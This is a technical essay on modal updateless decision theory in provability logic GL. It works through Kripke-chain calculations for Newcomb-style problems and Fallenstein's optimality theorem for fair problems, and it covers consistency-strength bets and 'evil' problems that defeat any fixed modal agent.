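So □ⁿ⊥ is true at exactly the first n worlds. Since □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ expresses the inconsistency of PA+n, world n describes a situation in which PA+n is inconsistent but all the weaker theories in the sequence are consistent. At world 0, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. If PA is sound, none of these situations is the actual one. The worlds are not moments in time, so an agent whose action differs from world to world is not changing its mind.

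The first example is the agent that considers two-boxing first and faces the predictor who runs it. Its equation is a ↔ ¬□a, where a means that the agent one-boxes. At world 0, □a is true, so a is false. At world 1, □a is false because a is false at world 0, so a is true. The same holds at every later world. These are the values of ¬□⊥, the solution given earlier.

The self-reference causes no trouble because a occurs only inside a box, so its value at any world depends only on its values at lower worlds, which are already in the table. The equation a ↔ ¬a has no box, so calculating the value of a at world 0 would require already knowing that value.

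### Why one chain suffices and what the final value means

GL proves a formula exactly when it is true at every world of every finite Kripke model whose relation is transitive and never relates a world to itself. Most of these models branch, so it isn't obvious that a single line of worlds can replace them all.

The rank of a world is the length of the longest path that starts from it. A world of rank n has access to worlds of every rank below n, and to no others, because its longest path passes through a world of each lower rank and the relation is transitive. Suppose that, for every m below n, a closed formula φ has the same value at all worlds of rank m as at world m of the chain. Then □φ has the same value at a world of rank n as at world n of the chain, since both depend on the values of φ at ranks 0 to n−1. The connectives preserve this agreement. By induction, a closed formula that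 fails in some finite model also fails somewhere on the chain.

Variables break this argument, because p may be true at one world and false at another of the same rank. For example, the formula

□(p ∧ □p → q) ∨ □(q ∧ □q → p)

is true at every world of the chain whatever values p and q have there, but it fails in a model with two branches, one ending in a world where only p is true and the other in a world where only q is true. GL therefore does not prove it. Adding the formula as an axiom gives a stronger logic, GL.3, whose models are lines. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, checked in the proof assistant Lean 4 that GL.3 and GL prove the same closed formulas, a theorem of Valentini and Solitro. The chain also appears in Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, as the simplest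 of a family of universal models for logics with several boxes.

The table has infinitely many columns, but only finitely many need to be calculated. A boxed formula □φ can change value only once along the chain, from true to false, because once φ fails at some world, □φ is false at all later ones. If no box in the calculation changes between world n and world n+1, every formula has the same value at both worlds, since all the other values depend on the boxes. Any formula that is false at world n+1 was then already false at world n, so no box changes at world n+2, and the same argument applies to every later world. Until the values stop changing, each step makes at least one box false, so with k different boxes all values are constant from world k onwards.

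This constant value is φ's truth value in the natural numbers. Suppose φ is true from world N onwards. The formula ¬□ᴺ⊥ is true at exactly the worlds from N onwards, so ¬□ᴺ⊥ → φ is true at every world. GL therefore proves this implication, and so does PA. Hence PA+N proves φ. If PA is sound, so is PA+N, and φ is true. If φ is eventually false, the same argument applies to ¬φ.

Solovay proved a general version of this in his second completeness theorem. He formed a logic, S, by adding □A → A to GL for every A and, to keep S consistent, dropping the rule that infers □A from a theorem A. S proves exactly the modal formulas whose instances in arithmetic are all true. Saitou and Noguchi verified this theorem in Lean, and also that S proves a formula exactly when it is eventually always true on certain chains attached to finite models.

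It follows that for every closed formula, some PA+n proves either the formula or its negation. This is not true of arithmetical sentences in general. Barasz and colleagues mention that one can write players whose action depends on whether all the theories PA+n are consistent, which none of these theories can decide. The action of an agent written in closed modal formulas cannot depend on a statement that all of these theories leave undecided.

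The table also shows which theory is strong enough to predict an agent. If the agent takes an action at every world from n onwards, PA+n proves that the agent takes it. Otherwise, PA+n does not prove this.

### Modal UDT against the proof-seeking predictor

With the proof-seeking predictor, box B is full exactly when □a is true. Let modal UDT search for proofs in PA, with one-boxing as the action it considers first. It goes through the four payoffs from best to worst and makes two searches for each:

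| Provable claim | In terms of a | If the search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing yields $1,001,000 | □¬a | one-box |
| Two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | □(a ∨ □a) | two-box |
| One-boxing yields $1,000,000 | □(a → □a) | one-box |
| Two-boxing yields $1,000,000 | □a | two-box |
| One-boxing yields $1,000 | □¬a | one-box |
| Two-boxing yields $1,000 | □(□a → a) | two-box |
| One-boxing yields $0 | □(a → ¬□a) | one-box |
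| Two-boxing yields $0 | □a | two-box |

The middle column comes from substituting the payoff formulas. The payoff of $1,001,000 requires two-boxing, so "if I one-box, I get $1,001,000" holds only if the agent doesn't one-box, and it reduces to ¬a. "If I two-box, I get $1,001,000" means the agent one-boxes or box B is full, which is a ∨ □a. The other entries follow the same way.

The eight searches involve only six different formulas. One can run the agent at each world as an ordinary program, reading the answers to its searches from the columns to the left.

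At world 0 every search succeeds, so the agent stops at the first one and one-boxes. Box B is full because □a is true, and the agent gets $1,000,000. At world 1, □¬a is false because the agent one-boxed at world 0. The formula a ∨ □a was true at world 0, so the search for it succeeds and the agent two-boxes. Box B is still full because the agent one-boxes at the only lower world, so the agent gets $1,001,000.

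At world 2 the agent two-boxes again for the same reason, since a ∨ □a was true at world 1 because □a was. But now the agent two-boxes at a lower world, so box B is empty and the agent gets $1,000. This makes a ∨ □a false at world 2, so at world 3 the agent moves on to a → □a. That formula is true at every lower world, so the agent one-boxes. Box B is empty, so the payoff is $0 and a → □a is false at world 3. From world 4 onwards no search succeeds.

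| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| □¬a | true | false | false | false | false |
| □(a ∨ □a) | true | true | true | false | false |
| □(a → □a) | true | true | true | true | false |
| □a | true | true | false | false | false |
| □(□a → a) | true | true | false | false | false |
| □(a → ¬□a) | true | false | false | false | false |
| Action | one-box | two-box | two-box | one-box | default |
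| Box B | full | full | empty | empty | empty |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 or $0 |

The rows for □a and □(□a → a) agree everywhere, as they must by Löb's theorem, which is a useful check on the arithmetic.

The last column shows the actual result, in which modal UDT takes its default action. It gets $1,000 if the default is two-boxing and $0 if the default is one-boxing, because the box is empty. An agent that one-boxes unconditionally takes the same action as the one-boxing version of modal UDT but gets $1,000,000, because PA proves its choice.

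One can read off the solution of the agent's equation from the action row. With one-boxing as the default, a is true at world 0 and from world 3 onwards, which gives

a ↔ □⊥ ∨ ¬□³⊥.

With two-boxing as the default, a is true only at worlds 0 and 3, which gives

a ↔ □⊥ ∨ (¬□³⊥ ∧ □⁴⊥).

So PA+3 proves that the one-boxing version one-boxes, but the predictor searches only in PA. Letting her search in PA+3 would also change the agent's equation, so this table can't show what would happen in that case.

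A direct argument confirms the result without using the worlds, by showing that none of the six formulas in the searches can be true if PA is sound:

- If PA proved ¬a, the agent would one-box immediately, and PA would have proved a falsehood.
- If PA proved a ∨ □a, the agent would two-box. Then a would be false, so □a would have to be true, and PA would have proved the falsehood a.
- PA does not prove a, because it would then also prove a ∨ □a. By Löb's theorem it doesn't prove □a → a either.
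- If PA proved a → □a, the agent would one-box. Then a would be true, hence also □a, and the previous point excludes this.
- The remaining candidate is a → ¬□a. PA proves that if PA is inconsistent, every search succeeds, the agent one-boxes at the first one, and the predictor finds her proof as well. In symbols, PA proves □⊥ → (a ∧ □a). If it also proved a → ¬□a, it would prove ¬□⊥, its own consistency.

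The last point depends on which action the agent considers first. If it considers two-boxing first, the search for a ∨ □a comes before all the others. A proof of a would make this search succeed, and the agent would two-box. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □a → ¬a, which is equivalent to a → ¬□a. There is therefore always a proof that this agent gets $0 if it one-boxes.

The table for this order, with the searches arranged accordingly, is:

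| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □(a ∨ □a): two-box | true | true | false | false |
| □¬a: one-box | true | true | true | false |
| □a: two-box | true | false | false | false |
| □(a → □a): one-box | true | true | true | false |
| □(□a → a): two-box | true | false | false | false |
| □(a → ¬□a): one-box | true | true | true | true |
| Action | two-box | two-box | one-box | one-box |
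| Box B | full | empty | empty | empty |
| Payoff | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

The agent one-boxes and gets nothing, whatever its default action. The solution is a ↔ ¬□□⊥, so PA+2 is the first theory in the sequence to prove that the agent one-boxes.

This predictor's problem isn't fair in the technical sense, so a defender of modal UDT can blame her for part of the loss. But the agent's own rule also contributes to the $0. Two-boxing would have paid $1,000. PA cannot prove this because it cannot rule out that a two-boxer finds a full box. The agent therefore acts on the one payoff it can prove, which is the worst in the problem.

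### The program of February 2015

In February 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares took Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma and extended it to modal UDT. Their addition, in the programming language Haskell, is a function with three inputs: the proof strength, the universe and the default action. Its body consists of one loop over outcomes, a second loop over actions inside it, and a single test:

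```
mIf (boxk level (Var b %> univ a)) (mReturn b)
```

Here `a` is an outcome and `b` an action, unlike in the formulas above. `Var b` stands for "the agent takes action b", `univ a` for "outcome a occurs", and `%>` for "implies". `boxk level` tests whether the implication is provable in PA+`level`. If it is, the function returns b. The code follows the verbal definition of modal UDT almost word for word, so trying a variant, such as a different search order, requires changing only a line or two.

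Fallenstein and Soares ran the program on Newcomb's problem with the proof-seeking predictor and found that modal UDT takes its default action, whatever that is. They thought they had earlier proved a different result on a whiteboard. When the program's output contradicted it, they rechecked their proof and found a mistake. The corrected proof agreed with the program.

The episode is good evidence that such a program is useful, since two people who knew the subject well had got a small problem wrong. It is weaker evidence that the program is correct. Fallenstein had written the code quickly, did not guarantee that it was right, and asked others to check it. However, a reader can check this particular result without the code by recomputing the first table above in a few minutes, and the direct argument reaches the same conclusion.

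The calculation adds a condition that Fallenstein's statement of the result left out. The agent falls back on its default only if it considers one-boxing first. If it considers two-boxing first, it one-boxes even if its default is two-boxing. This dependence is easy to miss in a program that tries the actions in their listed order, because the order looks like a matter of notation.

### How much computation it takes

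Pakhomov notes that GL's decision problem is PSPACE-complete even for formulas with a single variable. Without variables, the problem can be solved in polynomial time by evaluating the formula along the chain. The truth value of a formula with k different boxes stops changing by world k, so a program needs only a table with at most k+1 columns, one per world, and one row for each part of the formula. It computes each entry from earlier ones.

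The calculation therefore stays manageable for long closed formulas as well as the short ones Fallenstein had in mind. In the proof-seeking predictor's problem, the bound guarantees that everything is constant from world 6 onward, but it actually becomes constant by world 4.

Preparing the formulas badly can still waste a lot of computation. The crude translation of an agent into a formula has to cover all 256 patterns of answers to the eight searches, although only five of those patterns occur in the first table. Running the agent separately at each world avoids both the translation and the need to solve the fixed point equation first.

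Searching for proofs in stronger theories takes only moderately more work. A search in PA+n involves the formulas □⊥, □□⊥ and so on up to □ⁿ⊥, so it adds at most n boxes and at most n columns to the table. This depends on GL being able to express all these theories with one box operator. Pakhomov studies the logic GLP, which has infinitely many box operators for increasingly strong kinds of provability. He proves that closed formulas can still be decided in polynomial time if the number of operators is fixed in advance, but that the problem is PSPACE-complete if formulas may use any of them.

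### Verified provers for GL

A program can compute a wrong answer because its evaluator has a bug or because someone entered the agent or the problem incorrectly. Proof assistants reduce the first risk by having a small, trusted core check every inference of a proof. A bug outside the core may prevent a proof from succeeding but cannot make a false theorem pass. The Haskell program has no such protection.

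Most of the verified work on deciding GL uses the proof assistant HOL Light. Perini Brogi (2021), in *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic*, described a machine-checked proof that GL proves exactly the formulas that hold in its Kripke models. Such a theorem already gives a way to decide whether GL proves a formula, by searching finite models for one in which the formula fails. Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2022), in *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light*, estimate that this method would need exponential space, so they wrote a prover that searches for a proof in a calculus whose formulas carry labels for worlds. If the search succeeds, HOL Light produces a theorem stating that GL proves the formula. If it fails, the prover returns enough information to construct a countermodel.

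*Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (2025) describes HOLMS, a library that extends this approach to several modal logics, including GL, and has an automated prover.

The Lean development is stronger on theory but less useful for calculation. In April 2025, Saitou and Noguchi completed a machine-checked proof of Solovay's first completeness theorem, which justifies using GL in place of PA. As far as they know, it is the first such proof in any proof assistant. They also verified the fixed point theorem, including uniqueness, and proved in Lean that the search in their version of the labelled calculus always ends. The HOL Light prover relies on a pen-and-paper proof of this. However, their version does not run as an automatic tool, as the HOL Light prover does. Lean can compute a fixed point from their proof of the fixed point theorem only after a user has entered a suitable derivation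 by hand.

The existing tools could already certify results like the ones above. Take the agent that considers one-boxing first and has one-boxing as its default. After the search for a ∨ □a has failed, no later search can make it two-box, because each of those would require a proof of a. Its equation therefore shortens to

a ↔ □¬a ∨ ¬□(a ∨ □a).

Let H be the proposed solution □⊥ ∨ ¬□³⊥. A GL prover can check that H ↔ □¬H ∨ ¬□(H ∨ □H) is a theorem, and because fixed points are unique, any other solution is provably equivalent to H. The prover cannot check that the equation correctly describes the agent and the predictor. That would require defining modal UDT and modal decision problems inside a proof assistant and deriving the equation there, which nobody appears to have done in HOL Light or Lean.

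## Proofs that modal UDT does best when only actions matter

A calculation on the chain of worlds covers only one agent in one problem, but Fallenstein proved a result about all fair problems. A problem is fair if GL proves that agents who take the same action get the same outcome. The proof-seeking predictor's problem is not fair, so the result does not cover it.

### The theorem and the order of its quantifiers

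Fallenstein's theorem is this:

For every fair modal decision problem P, there is a true closed formula φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA+φ, gets the best outcome that any modal agent can get in P.

PA+φ is PA with φ added as an axiom. GL can express the search just as it can for the theories PA+n, which are the special cases where φ is ¬□ⁿ⊥.

The axiom in the theorem can depend on the problem. No single true axiom works for every fair problem, because for any modal decision theory, including modal UDT with any fixed axiom, one can construct a fair problem in which it does worse than some other agent.

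"Best" here means best compared with other agents. As *Third-person counterfactuals* points out, the theorem is about whether another agent would have done better in the same problem, not whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently. These questions can have different answers if the problem contains a prediction of one particular agent, because the prediction is still about that agent when another takes her place.

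The theorem adapts a result about agents with a limit on the length of their proofs. Fallenstein, Soares and Kenny Easwaran proved that result earlier in 2014, when Easwaran visited MIRI for two days. It is more complicated than the modal version, and they had not yet published it when the modal version appeared.

### The proof

Let the problem have actions 1 to m and outcomes 1 to n, with outcome 1 the best. A constant agent takes the same action in every problem. The constant agent for action i has ⊤ as its i-th formula and ⊥ as all the others. When we put this agent into the problem, exactly one outcome formula is true, and we write f(i) for the corresponding outcome.

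Any other agent that takes action i has formulas with the same truth values as those of the constant agent, so by fairness it also gets f(i). The function f is therefore the true map from actions to outcomes for every agent, and the best outcome any agent can get is the best value of f. Let j\* be this outcome, and let i\* be the first action that leads to it.

The axiom φ is this map written as a formula:

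P with outcome f(1) for constant agent 1, and P with outcome f(2) for constant agent 2, and so on up to m.

The part for action i is P_f(i)(⊥, …, ⊤, …, ⊥), with ⊤ in the i-th place. Each part is a closed formula and is true by the definition of f. PA might not be able to prove it, so the agent may need it as an axiom.

With this axiom, the agent can prove that i\* leads to j\*. We can reason in PA+φ as follows:

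1. Suppose that I take action i\*.
2. Exactly one of my action formulas is true, so they all agree with those of the constant agent for i\*.
3. By fairness, I get the same outcome as that constant agent.
4. By φ, that outcome is j\*.

So PA+φ proves "I take action i\* → outcome j\* occurs". Line 3 shows why the definition of a fair problem requires GL to prove the fairness condition. If the condition were true but unprovable, the agent could not use it.

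It remains to show that the agent does not stop earlier at a misleading proof. Each earlier check is for an outcome better than j\*, or for j\* with an action that comes before i\*. Suppose one of these checks succeeds, and the first to succeed is for action i and outcome j. Since PA is sound and φ is true, PA+φ is sound, so the conditional that the agent proved is true. The agent then takes action i, which makes the antecedent true, so it gets outcome j.

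But no agent can get anything better than j\*, so j must be j\*. Then i is an action before i\* that leads to j\*, which contradicts the choice of i\* as the first such action. So none of the earlier checks succeeds, and the agent takes i\* and gets j\*.

This is Slepnev's 2010 argument for trusting the theorem that the agent acts on, and it does not extend to actions the agent does not take. For example, if the agent were not going to take i\*, there could be a proof that i\* leads to some terrible outcome. But modal UDT goes through the outcomes from best to worst, so it finds the proof that i\* leads to j\* before it looks for proofs about worse outcomes.

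The proof uses only the part of φ about i\*, so an axiom that gives only the result of the best action is enough for modal UDT. Slepnev's 2011 agent, which gives up unless it can prove a payoff for every action, would need the result of every action. Fallenstein also checked that the theorem should hold for a version of modal UDT with the chicken rule.

One could object that the axiom gives the agent the answer. Constant agents satisfy a theorem of the same form, since for every fair problem the constant agent that always takes i\* does best. Fallenstein's theorem is slightly less empty, because an agent that searches for proofs could have all the information it needs and still act on a misleading proof, and the theorem rules this out. But it is weak evidence that modal UDT makes good decisions if someone has to write the right decision into its axioms first. Two later improvements make the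 result more interesting.

### Doing as well as any rival the agent can predict

Paul Christiano, a coauthor of the Prisoner's Dilemma paper, suggested comparing modal UDT with one rival at a time, and Fallenstein worked out the proof. Let T be any modal decision theory, P any fair problem and φ any true closed formula. If PA+φ proves that T takes action i in P and gets outcome j, then modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA+φ, gets outcome j or a better one.

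The proof needs only a small change. PA+φ proves that T acts like the constant agent for action i and gets outcome j. By fairness, it also proves that any agent that takes action i gets outcome j, and in particular "I take action i → outcome j occurs". Modal UDT's search therefore stops no later than when it checks this implication. If it stops earlier, it has found a proof that some action leads to an outcome at least as good as j, and by soundness it gets that outcome.

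The original theorem follows if we take the constant agent for i\* as the rival and let φ state its result. Christiano's version also implies that an agent whose axiom is fixed in advance does at least as well as every rival it can predict, in every fair problem. Constant agents do not have this property. For example, if the prize is for action 2, the agent that always takes action 1 loses to the agent that always takes action 2, although PA can easily prove what both agents do and what they get.

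The proof system must be able to prove the result of the rival's action as well as predict the action itself. PA always proves which action a constant agent takes, but it may be unable to prove what that action leads to. When it can't, the constant agent can beat modal UDT without doing any reasoning.

Whether this counts against modal UDT depends on what one expects of a decision theory. One commenter on Fallenstein's work compared it to a contest between an updateless agent with 10 years to think and a causal decision theorist with 11. If the second agent wins because she had time to compute something the first did not, being better informed doesn't make her method of deciding better. Christiano's version compares the agents only where modal UDT has the relevant information. This standard seems reasonable, but it is lenient, since it excuses every loss caused by a weak proof system.

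### Why consistency axioms are enough

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff noticed that the agent does not need a special axiom for each problem. A sufficiently strong consistency axiom is enough, so one can use modal UDT exactly as before, with a single number n for its proof strength.

The depth of a formula is the largest number of boxes nested inside one another, so ⊥ has depth 0, □⊥ has depth 1 and □(□⊥ → ⊥) has depth 2. A closed formula of depth d has the same value at every world in the chain from world d onwards.

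This is clear for d=0, because a closed formula without boxes has the same value everywhere. Suppose that it holds for a formula C of depth d. At any world from d+1 onwards, □C is true exactly when C is true at worlds 0 to d and at any further worlds in between. C has the same value at those further worlds as at world d, so □C has the same value at every world from d+1 onwards. The ordinary connectives preserve this property.

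As shown earlier, PA+d, which is PA with the consistency axiom ¬□ᵈ⊥, proves any closed formula that is true at every world from d onwards. If φ is a closed formula of depth at most d, PA+d therefore proves whichever of φ and ¬φ is true.

Fallenstein's colleagues first knew this as an unpublished folk theorem, with a proof in a draft of the Prisoner's Dilemma paper. They later realized it was already in a textbook by the logician George Boolos. The underlying fact is that every closed formula is equivalent in GL to a Boolean combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, describes this fact as one of the oldest results of provability logic.

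The chain makes this easy to see. If C first fails at world m, then □C is true at worlds 0 to m and false afterwards, just like □ᵐ⁺¹⊥. If C never fails, □C is equivalent to ⊤. One can therefore replace the boxed parts of a formula one at a time, starting with the innermost. Icard and Joosten (2012), in *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations*, also use the formula ¬□ⁿ⊥ ∧ □ⁿ⁺¹⊥, which is true only at world n. They see their results as further evidence that statements of repeated consistency have a natural linear order. One number can replace a variety of axioms because every true closed formula follows from some ¬□ⁿ⊥, and each of these implies all the earlier ones.

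Suppose the formulas of a fair problem have depth at most d. Each part of the true map results from substituting ⊤ and ⊥ for the action variables. This adds no boxes, so PA+d proves every part. Modal UDT with proof strength d therefore does best. So does modal UDT with any greater proof strength, because the stronger theories are also sound and prove everything that PA+d proves.

For d=0, this means PA is strong enough for every problem whose formulas contain no provability operator (□). One example is the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs the agent, where we already found that modal UDT gets the million.

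This improvement also distinguishes modal UDT from constant agents. For any finite list of fair problems, if we set the proof strength to the greatest depth in the list, a single version of modal UDT does best in all of them. No constant agent can do best in both a problem that rewards only action 1 and a problem that rewards only action 2. So although the theorem allows the strength to depend on the problem, specifying the strength gives the agent far less information than specifying the best action would.

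The argument depends on the problem being written in closed modal formulas. An arithmetical problem could use the undecidable sentence that Barasz and colleagues mention, which states that all the theories PA+n are consistent, and reward action 1 if it is true and action 2 if it is false. Adding that sentence as an axiom would still let the agent prove that action 1 wins, as in the original theorem, but adding an axiom of the form ¬□ⁿ⊥ would not.

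### A bet on the consistency of PA

The smallest problem in which PA may be too weak is the earlier example of a fair problem that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it is not. With a for action 1 and u for winning the prize, its formula is

u ↔ (a ∧ ¬□⊥) ∨ (¬a ∧ □⊥).

PA is consistent, so the agent that always takes action 1 wins. Fallenstein used this problem as an example where modal UDT, searching in PA, cannot prove that any action leads to any outcome. It would then take its default action, which might be wrong.

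A hand calculation gives a different result. Suppose that the agent tries action 1 first. After substituting the formula for u, its four checks are as follows:

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □(a → ¬□⊥): action 1 wins, so take it | true | false | false | false |
| □(¬a → □⊥): action 2 wins, so take it | true | true | false | false |
| □(a → □⊥): action 1 loses, so take it | true | true | true | false |
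| □(¬a → ¬□⊥): action 2 loses, so take it | true | true | true | true |
| Action | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Is PA consistent at this world? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Prize | no | no | yes | no |

At world 0, every search succeeds and the agent takes action 1, which loses because PA is inconsistent there. The first check therefore fails from world 1 onwards. At world 1, the second check still succeeds and the agent takes action 2, which loses because PA is consistent there. The second check therefore fails from world 2 onwards. At world 2, the third check succeeds and the agent takes action 1, which wins, so the third check fails from world 3 onwards. The fourth check succeeds at every world, so the agent settles on action 2 and loses, whatever its default action.

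If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, so the agent's first check succeeds and the agent takes action 1. PA can prove this implication, □⊥ → a, and therefore its contrapositive, ¬a → ¬□⊥. The fourth check succeeds because this means that if the agent takes action 2, then PA is consistent and action 2 loses. The agent can prove no other claim about its options, so it takes action 2 even though it has proved that action 2 loses.

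Fallenstein's description is therefore wrong for an agent that tries action 1 first. The other order does not lead to the default action either. If the agent tries action 2 first, an inconsistent PA would make it take action 2. PA then proves □⊥ → ¬a, equivalently a → ¬□⊥, so action 1 wins. On the chain, this agent takes action 2 at worlds 0 and 1 and action 1 from world 2 onwards, and it gets the prize. Fallenstein was right that an agent based on PA can lose this bet, but the outcome depends on the order in which the agent tries the actions, not on its default.

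With proof strength 1, the agent that tries action 1 first asks whether PA proves

¬□⊥ → (a → ¬□⊥).

This is a tautology, so the first check succeeds, and the agent takes action 1 and wins. If it checks action 2 first, it takes action 2 at worlds 0 and 1 and action 1 at every later world, so it still wins. The problem has depth 1, and the theorem guarantees that strength 1 is enough for either order.

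The axiom from Fallenstein's original proof gives the same agent. The true map is that action 1 wins and action 2 loses, and both statements reduce to ¬□⊥, so PA+φ is PA+1. Christiano's version of the theorem also explains why the PA-based agent can lose to the agent that always takes action 1. PA proves that this constant agent takes action 1, but doesn't prove that it wins.

A similar problem appears as a pair of programs in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 always pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that this yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. In modal terms, its rule is

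a ↔ □(a → ¬□⊥).

At world 0, the agent takes action 1 and gets 0, so the box is false at every later world and the agent takes action 2. It gets 5 when it could have had 10. Modal UDT searching in PA does the same if it tries action 1 first. In both cases, replacing PA with PA+1 makes it trivial to prove that action 1 yields 10, and the agent gets 10. The only extra assumption the agent needs is that PA is consistent.

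### Choosing the strength, and problems that are not fair

There is a similar bet for every proof strength. Let the prize go to action 1 if PA+n is consistent and to action 2 otherwise, and let modal UDT search in PA+n, trying action 1 first. Worlds below n don't affect a search in PA+n, so the calculation is the same as before, shifted up by n worlds. The agent takes action 1 up to world n, action 2 at world n+1, action 1 at world n+2, and action 2 from then on, so it loses. Strength n+1 would have been enough to win. For an agent that tries action 2 first, exchanging the two actions in the bet gives the same result.

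So no proof strength is enough for every fair problem. Someone who knows the problem can count its nested boxes and choose a strength that is guaranteed to be enough. Modal UDT cannot do this, because its formulas take the outcomes as inputs but not the nesting depth of the formulas substituted for them, so its programmer must choose the strength in advance. A higher strength covers more problems and requires only moderately more computation, but the theorem gives no rule for how high to set it.

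The theorem gives no guarantee at any strength for problems that are not fair. Its proof fails at the first step, because there may be no map from actions to outcomes. For example, the proof-seeking predictor gives the million to some agents that one-box and nothing to others, so one-boxing has no single outcome to write down as an axiom.

The step in which the agent reasons about itself also fails. PA proves, without extra axioms, that the constant one-boxer gets the million against this predictor. But to apply this result to itself, the agent would have to infer "PA proves that I one-box" from "I one-box". Since □a does not follow from a, the agent cannot conclude that it would get what the constant one-boxer gets.

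Patrick LaVictoire described the problems covered by the theorem as the ones we might consider truly one-player games. In these problems, the agent reasons about the universe using proofs, while the universe only runs the agent. A predictor who also searches for proofs is more like a second player, and even if modal UDT knows how she treats other agents, it may not be able to infer how she will treat it.

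## Constructed problems that defeat every fixed agent

For every proof strength, there is a bet on consistency that modal UDT loses. Other decision theories written in modal formulas also fail to do best in every fair problem. For any such theory, a simple recipe produces a fair problem in which it gets only the second-best outcome, while an agent that always takes the same action gets the best. If the universe can also predict the agent by looking for proofs, there is a single pair of problems such that every modal decision theory fails in at least one of the two.

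### A predictor who simulates somebody in particular

By May 2012, the LessWrong user drnickbone had described such problems in *Problematic Problems for TDT*. TDT is timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's predecessor to UDT. In one problem, a truthful predictor offers the usual two boxes and says she has already simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. She put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if the simulated agent one-boxed. A TDT agent reasons that its choice will match the simulated one, so it takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can follow the same reasoning, conclude that box B is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000.

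drnickbone argued that this is at least as fair as Newcomb's problem, because the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes. An openly unfair predictor would leave box B empty for anyone who runs TDT. Some readers thought the difference was superficial. One of them objected that the predictor in effect fills both boxes for everyone except TDT agents, whose own choice settles what they find. Another answered that the problem still passes Yudkowsky's test of fairness, which looks only at what an agent does and what others predict it will do, and that this is why it is interesting.

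A third commenter doubted that the description defined a problem at all. The result of the simulation is part of the problem that the simulated agent faces, and a few English sentences cannot show that such a circular definition has a consistent solution. In provability logic, the fixed point theorem shows that it does.

### Building an evil problem

Fallenstein's formal version, the "evil" decision problem, works for any modal decision theory T with at least two actions and two outcomes. We can call T the victim. Let a stand for the list of the agent's action formulas and b for the list of the victim's, and let a ↔ b mean that the two lists agree throughout. The outcomes are:

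- best outcome: ¬(a ↔ b)
- second-best outcome: a ↔ b
- every other outcome: ⊥

Call this list F(a, b). It still has a gap where the victim's action belongs, and the construction fills it as follows:

1. Put b in both places and give the result to the victim, which yields the equation b ↔ T(F(b, b)).
2. T uses its inputs only inside boxes, so the equation is modalized and has a closed solution B.
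3. Let the evil problem be P(a) = F(a, B).

The victim T's action A in P must satisfy A ↔ T(F(A, B)). By step 1, B satisfies this equation, and solutions are unique up to provable equivalence, so A is provably equivalent to B. Because its action matches B, the victim gets the second-best outcome, while a constant agent that takes any other action gets the best.

The problem is fair by the definition used for the optimality theorem. B is a closed formula, so the only variables are those in a, which all stand outside boxes. Two agents that take the same action therefore get the same outcome, even if one is the victim and the other acts like it for different reasons.

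In the equation in step 1, b ↔ b is true whatever b is, so F(b, b) describes a universe where the second-best outcome always occurs. B is what the victim does when its action makes no difference, and P gives the prize to any agent that does something else. For example, if the victim always takes action 1, its evil problem rewards every other action.

If we rewrote T to act differently and rebuilt the problem from the new T, the prize would move too, so T does not overlook a better option. The construction shows only that other agents do better in the same problem. The optimality theorem uses "best" in this sense too.

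### Modal UDT as the victim

Let the victim be modal UDT with two actions, searching in PA and trying action 1 first, and let b now mean that it takes action 1. From the victim's point of view, the best outcome is ⊥ and the second-best is ⊤. "Action 1 leads to the best outcome" then reduces to ¬b, and "action 2 leads to the best outcome" reduces to b. "Action 1 leads to the second-best outcome" is a tautology, so the agent never gets past that search:

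| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| □¬b: take action 1 | true | false | false |
| □b: take action 2 | true | true | false |
| □⊤: take action 1 | true | true | true |
| Action | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The victim settles on action 1 and gets the second-best outcome, whatever its default action. In symbols, b ↔ □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥.

The same table solves drnickbone's problem with the two boxes, if action 1 is one-boxing and the simulated agent is modal UDT. Modal UDT cannot get the top payoff of $1,001,000, because it would need to two-box while its simulation one-boxes. Its first two searches therefore reduce to □¬b and □b again, and its third is for a proof that if it one-boxes, it gets $1,000,000, which is a tautology. So modal UDT one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, while an agent that always two-boxes gets $1,000 more. drnickbone noted that box A could hold anything up to $1,000,000,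 in which case the two-boxing agent could get up to twice as much as modal UDT.

Next, put modal UDT with proof strength 1 into the evil problem of the PA-based version. The problem does not change, so b keeps the values just calculated. Let a mean that the stronger agent takes action 1. It wins with action 1 if b is false and with action 2 if b is true. A search in PA+1 succeeds at a world if the formula holds at every lower world except world 0, which gives:

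| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's action | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PA+1 proves a → ¬b: take action 1 | true | true | true | false |
| PA+1 proves ¬a → b: take action 2 | true | true | true | true |
| Stronger agent's action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Outcome | second-best | best | second-best | best |

The stronger agent settles on action 2 and gets the best outcome, even though it can't prove what the victim does. PA+1 doesn't prove b, because b is false at world 1. But PA+1 does prove ¬a → b, which holds at world 1 because the stronger agent takes action 1 there.

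This success depends on the order in which the stronger agent tries its actions. If it tries action 2 first, with the victim and the problem unchanged, it takes action 2 at worlds 0 and 1, action 1 at world 2, action 2 at world 3, and action 1 from world 4 onwards. By then the only claim it can prove about its options is that action 1 leads to the second-best outcome, so it takes action 1 and does no better than the victim.

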